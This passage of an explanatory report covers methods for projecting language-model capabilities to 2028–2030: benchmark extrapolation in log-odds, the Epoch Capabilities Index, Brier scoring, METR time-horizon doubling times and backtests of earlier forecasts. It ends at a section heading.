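# Projecting language-model capabilities two to four years ahead

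## What is being projected and how a projection is judged

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies train these models further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with other software. Projecting their capabilities means estimating what they will be able to do in the future. Research funders, universities and journals need these estimates because their commitments run for years. For example, a funder that approves a three-year project on methods for reviewing the scientific literature is implicitly guessing how much of that work a model will do unaided by the time the project ends.

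### Capability, use and effect

The forecast "AI will write research papers by 2029" could mean that the best model will be able to produce an acceptable paper (capability), that researchers will commonly use models to write their papers (use), or that the literature will have changed as a result, with more papers or worse ones (effect). A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

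A forecast made in April 2026 that models' ability to do professional work, their use by businesses and their economic effect would all rise in step by November would have been right about ability, half right about use and probably wrong about economic effect. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, reports that the company's July model, GPT-5.6, outperformed its April model, GPT-5.5, on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active business user to OpenAI's largest reasoning models rose 3.5 times, while requests to all its models rose only 1.4 times. Departments whose tasks had improved most on the test tended to shift more of their requests to the large models, but the correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation to other causes. With so few departments,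 it could also be due to chance. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the economic impact of AI seems to be growing more slowly than the list of tests on which models beat people.

Price and restricted access explain part of the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tops that index at its strongest setting, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that each task in the index costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes, and few people will pay that for routine work. Prices fall fast, however. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that OpenAI's everyday model from November, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the score of the company's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra,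 at $1.01 a task instead of $6.24. Companies also hold some abilities back. Anthropic sells a second version of the model behind Fable 5.2, called Mythos 5.2, which doesn't have the same safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available only to approved organisations. A forecast about the best model may therefore describe a system that most readers won't be able to use on the forecast date.

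### The terms of a forecast

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score was 2.5% when the benchmark came out and 15.8% by July 2026.

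That score has plenty of room to rise, so a forecast of its value in 2029 would still mean something. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has almost no room left, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. A forecast for 2028 stated as a score on that test would now be of little use, because the score can rise by only two more percentage points.

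One remedy is to pool many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, does this in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which it describes as a single scale for comparing models over time. But pooling hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A forecaster who refers to "the best model" therefore needs to specify what it is best at.

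Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the input that forecasters have used most, and it is getting harder to observe. Epoch AI's table of models and scores includes a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but no figure for the leading American models of 2026. Compute alone also does not determine capability. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released eight months after GPT-5, has almost the same score in the table but used an estimated one-seventh of the compute.

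### Why two to four years is a long time

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Two to four years is roughly the length of a research grant, and a study that begins with one generation of models is often published when a newer generation is in use. A forecast six months ahead is mostly about models that companies are already training, whereas a forecast three years ahead is about models that nobody has begun to build.

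The leading language model changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch's count, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about twenty times during a three-year grant. By the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 in the year to 18 November.

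Some of this turnover is probably noise. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, scores 155.85, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released two months earlier, scores 154.72, but the interval around each score is more than nine points wide. A new leader can also be only slightly better than the previous one. For someone planning a study, how much scores rise over several years matters more than which model is first, but the turnover means that a result about a named model soon becomes outdated.

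### Scoring a forecast

A forecast needs wording that lets an outsider settle it, and such wording is hard to write. Metaculus, a platform where people post forecasts on questions with written rules, has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). A forecast like "Models will do research" would be much harder to settle than a typical Metaculus question. "A model will score above 50% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028" is better because it gives an outsider a benchmark, a threshold and a date to check.

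Forecasters usually answer questions about a date or quantity with a median and an interval. They think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and an 80% interval leaves a 10% chance beyond each end. A forecaster might give a median of 2029 for when a model will pass some test, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2038. The interval extends further after the median than before it because progress might stall. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of her 80% intervals contain the true value, and if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

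Calibration alone is cheap, since anyone can be safe by being vague. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters therefore use the Brier score, which rewards calibration and also the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

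Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 10% probability to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and one of 90% would have scored 0.01. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and confident errors raise it the most.

Results from Bosse and colleagues help show what counts as a good score. They had language models forecast 1,499 questions on politics, markets, court cases, the weather and other news. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179 (lower is better). About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who answered 29% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.21 without knowing anything about any particular question.

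A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. Bosse and colleagues write that each question gives "only a single draw" from the range of possible outcomes. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the forecast may still have been exactly right, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

Suppose two forecasters face a series of events, each with a true chance of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. Over many questions, the first averages a score of 0.21 and the second 0.22. On any one question, the first forecaster's score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it does not, so luck has a much larger effect than the average difference of 0.01. It would take about 340 unrelated questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.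 Bosse and colleagues could collect enough questions because theirs all came due within three months. Results from four-year forecasts accumulate far more slowly. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and the four-year forecasts people made in response are just now coming due.

Several misses in the same direction are better evidence than one. If a forecaster's medians are sound, each outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of the median. If the questions are also independent, the chance that five outcomes in a row all show faster progress than she expected is one in 32, or about 3%. But questions about the same technology are not independent, because one advance in training methods can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science together. If the five outcomes were perfectly correlated, five misses would be no stronger evidence than one, and their probability would be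 50%. Real cases lie somewhere between 3% and 50%, and usually nobody can say where. Similarly, if thirty forecasters who read the same papers all predict too little progress on a benchmark, they may have made a single shared mistake. Misses in one direction are stronger evidence when they come from different years, methods and kinds of target.

### Where the strongest models stand

In late November 2026 the leading models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mynavi News reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Other tests rank them differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering eleven fields from chip design to law, but calls it bad at software engineering. OpenAI puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last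 Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The most striking results are claims by the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the model with solving two open problems in black hole physics and with taking 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 ran more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a working operating system. Models remain uneven at ordinary office work. Epoch tests them on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the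 best two averaged 65% on the scoring scheme that Hong and colleagues used, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Three bases for a projection

Forecasters project from current capabilities to 2028 or 2030 in three main ways. Some extend trends in benchmark scores or in the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Others estimate how much computing power, data and money will go into future models and how capable those models will be as a result. A third group relies on judgment, by surveying experts, pooling the estimates of experienced forecasters or writing scenarios. Many projections combine the three. Forecasters disagree about how accurate earlier projections were, whether progress will keep its pace, and how far gains on tests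 carry over to real research and writing. They also disagree about how wide a range is needed to reflect the uncertainty at two years and at four.

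## Extending benchmark scores and capability indices

The simplest way to project capabilities is to plot the best scores of recent years against time and extend the trend. Forecasters who do this argue that the trend already reflects the combined effect of many causes, including more computing power, better training methods and bigger budgets, so they can extend it without claiming to know which discoveries or data centres will bring the next gains. For this reason Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use a model's release date as their main input. They regard it as "a good aggregate measure" of improved algorithms and growing training compute. Release dates are also public, unlike the training compute of most recent models.

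Epoch AI reasoned similarly in a report on AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch extended trends in compute, power and data, judged that the likely bottlenecks could be overcome, and then projected performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

### From percentages to log-odds

Benchmark scores are capped at 100%, so they cannot rise in a straight line for long. They tend to follow an S-curve because a typical benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A weak model solves only the easy tasks, and early improvements add little to its score. Once models are good enough for the medium tasks, each small improvement adds many correct answers and the score rises quickly. Near the top, only the hardest tasks remain and progress slows again.

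Forecasters straighten this curve by converting the score into log-odds. If p is the share of tasks that a model solves, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the best model scored 10% on a benchmark last year and the best model now scores 25%. Last year's model solved one task for every nine it failed, and this year's solves one for every three, so the ratio of successes to failures has tripled. In log-odds, this is a rise of 1.10, from −2.20 to −1.10. If the ratio triples every year, it will reach 1:1 next year (a score of 50%), 3:1 in two years (75%) and 9:1 in three (90%). A straight line through the percentages adds 15 points a year and gives only 55% in two years and 70% in three. Extended backward, it gives an impossible score of −5% for the year before last.

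Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, especially when the scores are low. The same calculation gives 83% in two years if last year's true score was 8%, but 67% if it was 12%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, 8% and 12% are only four tasks apart.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins benchmarks, most of which saturate within a year or two. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the study. Their method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and it assumes that

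expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-curve that turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Models with scores on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B 90% on an easy benchmark, while B scores 10% and model C 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. In log-odds, B is then 2.2 above A and C is 2.2 above B, so C is 4.4 above A even though A and C were not tested on the same benchmark.

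The real calculation does this for all models and benchmarks at once. After dropping any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and adjusts these numbers to minimize the squared errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values.

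The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore assign one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, yet the abilities of the leading models rise in a roughly straight line over time. Supporters can fairly cite this as evidence that they did not build the trend into the method.

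### The record since GPT-4 and the line to 2028

The table shows some of the models that set a new high on the index.

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
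| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |

The figures up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, and Lee gives the last one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Epoch puts the model level with Anthropic's Fable.

Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), it has risen 14 points a year on Epoch AI's fitted line. The average from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is about 11 points a year. Over three years, projecting 14 points a year instead of 11 adds nine points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A forecaster who in early 2024 had extended the line from GPT-4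 to Claude 3 Opus, which were released almost a year apart but differ by only 0.3 points, would have predicted almost no progress.

Ho and colleagues projected three years ahead from October 2025. The frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) on their scale, which puts GPT-5's ability at 2.65. Extending that trend gave about 4.4 by October 2028. They compare the gain to three more steps like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or two like the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

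The two models that anchor the published index allow a rough conversion, which puts 4.4 units at about 192 ECI points. The same line passes through about 164 in September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 was close to the projection after almost a year. Epoch's newer rate of 14 points a year gives a similar result, rising from 166 to about 195 in October 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both lines draw on much of the same data.

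### What backtests have found

David Owen ran an early backtest in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). Using 36 models from 11 families, he fitted S-curves to the scores of the smaller models and predicted the scores of the larger ones. When he predicted across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error for overall scores on two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, was 6 percentage points. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but much larger for some because models went abruptly from failing to succeeding. A forecast of a broad average therefore deserves more confidence than a forecast that models will master a particular task.

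Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in two and a half years, so Owen's result would be relevant to planning a research grant. But he chose his held-out models by size rather than release date, so his 6-point error does not account for changes in training methods over that time.

Pimpale and colleagues did test across time. They split 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted their curves to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and so on. They compared six methods on six benchmarks. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, and then convert it into a score. Elo is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website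 where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. PC-1 is a single number that captures as much as possible of what models' scores on different benchmarks have in common. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
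| Straight to the benchmark | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two best methods use the release date to estimate a general capability measure, then predict benchmark scores from that measure. Their performance supports using both release dates and a capability index. However, each test period contained few frontier models, and some periods lasted only two months. Errors of 8 to 10 points are not small at such short lead times, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer lead times.

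Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts whose target dates have passed. They predicted that the best systems would score 87% in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix. In December 2025, the best company-reported score collected in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) was 80.9%. The forecast was about six points too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too cautious. It was still much more accurate than assuming no change, since the best public system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% when they wrote.

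They expected 90% on the same benchmark around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In its review of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the vendor blog CodingFleet gives 93.9% as the highest company-reported score for a Claude model, though the blog is not a strong source. If that figure is right, the forecast date was good too. They also forecast 54% in January 2026 for models running in their own simple software, but checking this would require running newer models in that software. For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering in machine learning, they had scores for only eight frontier models. They expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but their interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

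Ho and colleagues backtested the index by extending its trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and comparing the projection with the following year's results. The projection was slightly too low. They had chosen the least favourable date they could, just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that later raised the frontier was a reasoning model. Such a small error across such a large change in training methods is encouraging, but this was only one test over one year.

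Scores also go out of date when the model stays the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated material, such as medical abstracts, patents and court opinions. They used each model's accuracy on earlier years' material to predict its accuracy on the next year's. Using only the latest year reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all the years. With monthly data the reduction was about a fifth, and every method that modelled the trend reduced the error further. The results show that a score on old questions is a poor guide to work on new ones. They don't show that a trend line will hold until 2029, because the study did not forecast the scores of future models. A score on old material can be too high or too low for newer material. GPT-5.6 was worse at predicting citations for newer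 scientific papers, but better at answering factual questions about newer news articles.

### Objections to extending the line

Some of the abilities that matter most to a funder in 2029 may have no benchmark today, or one on which every model scores zero. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't help with these, because a score of 0% has no finite log-odds and a series of zeros has no trend to extrapolate. Owen found that prediction works only once models have made some progress. An example of such an ability is judgment about which experiments are worth running. A benchmark called TasteVal is now meant to measure it, but thezvi suspects that it may measure experimental design instead and mentions that another writer, Gwern, has found serious problems with it.

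An index can continue through such gaps, as its supporters point out, because new benchmarks join the scale as old ones saturate. This lets a forecaster estimate how far ahead of today's models those of 2029 will be, but not what they will be able to do. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also uncertain when they enter the index. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest ones, on which few models have yet done well.

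Faults in a benchmark can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, so that a perfect model scores 90%, and the best score goes from 80% to 85%. A forecaster who takes 100% as the ceiling calculates a gain of 0.35 in log-odds, but the gain against the true ceiling is 0.75. Benchmark makers fix such faults by issuing new versions, but scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra included version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and version 2.0 of Frontier Code. Revisions disrupt an index less than a single benchmark, because the index's makers can drop a faulty test and refit the index to the rest.

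The software around a model can affect its score as much as the questions do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up, against 62.2% for the best public system. The difference is 1.2 in log-odds, more than a year's progress in the worked example above. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 70.3% with another, according to results that thezvi reproduces. A forecast of a benchmark score should therefore specify the benchmark version and the set-up.

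Benchmark questions on the web can also leak into training data, and a model can then score well from memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes the index rate those models too highly. As a partial remedy, it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable to the developer. If leakage raised the log-odds by the same amount in every year's scores, it would distort a projection less than a ranking, because the trend line would be higher but no steeper. Leakage that grows as benchmarks age would make the line too steep. The best check is whether new models do equally well on questions written after their training.

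Finally, an index has no natural unit. Epoch could have chosen any two numbers for its anchor models. It also refits the whole scale as data arrive, so GPT-5.2 Pro has 154.7 points in one of its tables and 155.1 in another. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

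Both groups therefore convert index points into time horizons. When the ECI began, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling about every four months. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that explains 85% of the variation between models in the logarithm of the time horizon. With it, they converted their projection for October 2028 into tasks of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. An extra 0.1 units of ability lengthens the time horizon by 45%, so small errors in ability become large errors in the time horizon. The 17-week figure is also hard to reproduce. For an ability of 4.4, the published formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 weeks at 40 hours a week or 11 weeks of work around the clock.

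## Extending the length of task that models can complete

Forecasters can also extrapolate the time horizon without first estimating a model's ability on an index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in its March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour is the person's working time, and the model may take far more or far less time.

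The measure's main attraction is its unit, because a funder who doesn't know what 14 points on the ECI are worth still knows what a day's or a month's work is. The scale also covers every generation of language model since 2019, whereas most benchmarks can compare only a few years' worth. It has no maximum, because METR can add longer tasks to the same scale once models master the longest ones. Even a hostile essay, Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, acknowledges the measure's standing by quoting the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calls it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

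| Release | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

Most of these figures come from journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure is from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figure is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

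### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. By Witkin's count, 66 were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks of roughly a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. One eight-hour task was to speed up a financial program by writing custom code for graphics chips.

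METR then runs a model on the tasks many times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. The next step, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to fit a logistic curve for each model, which relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it.

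The last step is to read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder gives its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. The gap is 3.4 doublings, which makes β about 0.41, so the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles. The same curve implies 95% success on tasks of about two minutes and 20% success on tasks of about 52 hours.

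Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer because length is not the only thing that makes a task hard. Models fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones. This creates a gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons, and the size of that gap can change from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but was about level with older models at 80%. A forecast of "the time horizon" therefore needs to state the success rate, and the 80% figure is more relevant for work that nobody will check closely.

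### The doubling times and what changed between them

METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (METR, 2026). It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The others were no longer available, needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is only mildly reassuring because those intervals were wide.

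The January results give a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The first figure is close to the original seven months, so the new tasks changed the long-run trend very little. The starting year matters more, as the table of models also shows. The horizon grew 5,400-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-5, or one doubling about every six months, but it grew 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, or one doubling about every three and a half months.

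METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes the larger set as already "nearly saturated" and mentions a correction to an error in METR's modelling. The published estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours, although METR's Joel Becker gave 14.5 hours in an interview.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update's reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, compared with the four months Newsroom America gives for the earlier plot. Both the tasks and the models changed between January's figure of 89 days (2.9 months) and November's 3.6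 months, so the longer doubling time does not show that progress has slowed.

### Month-long tasks by 2030

The 2025 paper made a much-quoted projection that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. If a month is 160 working hours, a 50-minute horizon that doubles every seven months would reach one month in just under four and a half years, in the second half of 2029.

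Progress has been much faster than the 2025 extrapolation. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have been a little under three hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, and even the lower bound is well above the extrapolated value. If the horizon then went back to doubling every seven months, it would still reach 160 hours in spring 2028. Lee also arrives at 2028, using a doubling time of six or seven months. For the kind of task METR measures, the 2025 extrapolation therefore looks about two years too late, although the date it gives has not yet arrived.

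Later forecasts were also too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a 12-hour horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, though she based this partly on an estimate she describes as very noisy.

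A related measure is the time horizon for answers that a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, researchers had projected that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' tasks are also close to saturation, so they allow for anything from 8 minutes to an hour, but even the low end is above the 7 minutes projected for 2028.

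### The projection to 2028 and 2030

A forecaster projects a horizon by multiplying its current value by 2 raised to the number of doublings, which is the lead time divided by the doubling time. A doubling time of four months gives six doublings over two years, or a factor of 64.

The latest model with a usable published value is Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon on METR's chart as four hours. This is a better starting point here than the 50% horizon because it is well within the range of tasks that METR has timed. Witkin notes that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the same doubling times can apply to both. The table assumes a 40-hour working week and a 2,000-hour working year.

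| Doubling time | Factor over two years | 80% horizon in early 2028 | Factor over four years | 80% horizon in early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 | 1 week | 116 | 12 weeks |
| 4 months | 64 | 6 weeks | 4,100 | 8 years |
| 3.6 months | 100 | 10 weeks | 10,300 | 21 years |

METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for the same model's 50% horizon and considers longer measurements unreliable. Starting from 16 hours would quadruple every length in the table.

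The choice of doubling time affects the projection much more at four years than at two. Shortening the doubling time from four months to 3.6, a difference of 12 days, multiplies the projected length by 1.6 after two years and 2.5 after four. Shortening it from seven months to 3.6 multiplies the projected length by about 9 after two years and 89 after four. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, so uncertainty about the current length matters about as much as uncertainty about the doubling time at two years, but the doubling time matters much more by four. The 89-day doubling time from January would multiply today's length by about 300 over two years, three times the largest factor in the table.

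The longest figures are also too long for the unit to be meaningful. Work that would take one person twenty-one years is a project for a team, and nobody could time a sample of people doing it alone. A funder can infer from such a result that models would get past every task METR could time if the trend continued, but not what the models would then be able to do.

Estimates of when models will reach a given task length vary less with the assumed doubling time than estimates of the length they will reach by a given date. For example, a funder can ask when the 80% horizon will reach a month of work, which is 5.3 doublings from four hours. That happens in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 or four months, and in spring 2029 if it doubles every seven. Those dates are only a year and a half apart, whereas the same doubling times give task lengths for 2030 that differ by a factor of 89.

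Ho and colleagues' index-based projection falls between the two rates. They project a 50% horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, which would require the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to double every five and a half months. The right rate depends on whether the recent pace lasts, and there is some evidence of further acceleration. For example, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

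### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a model's horizon reliably only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. The hardest tasks in the suite that METR used for Claude Opus 4.6 take people about 30 hours, and the model solved some of them. When that happens, the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply because there are too few failures to limit it. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's staff acknowledge the problem, and David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

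Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it. Estimating how long a task would take is cheaper, and Cotra says that METR already does this more often for its long tasks than for its short ones. The November suite has more long tasks, which should help bracket the strongest models' time horizons, but if the task lengths are estimates, errors in them will also make the measured horizons wrong.

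### Who was timed, and on what

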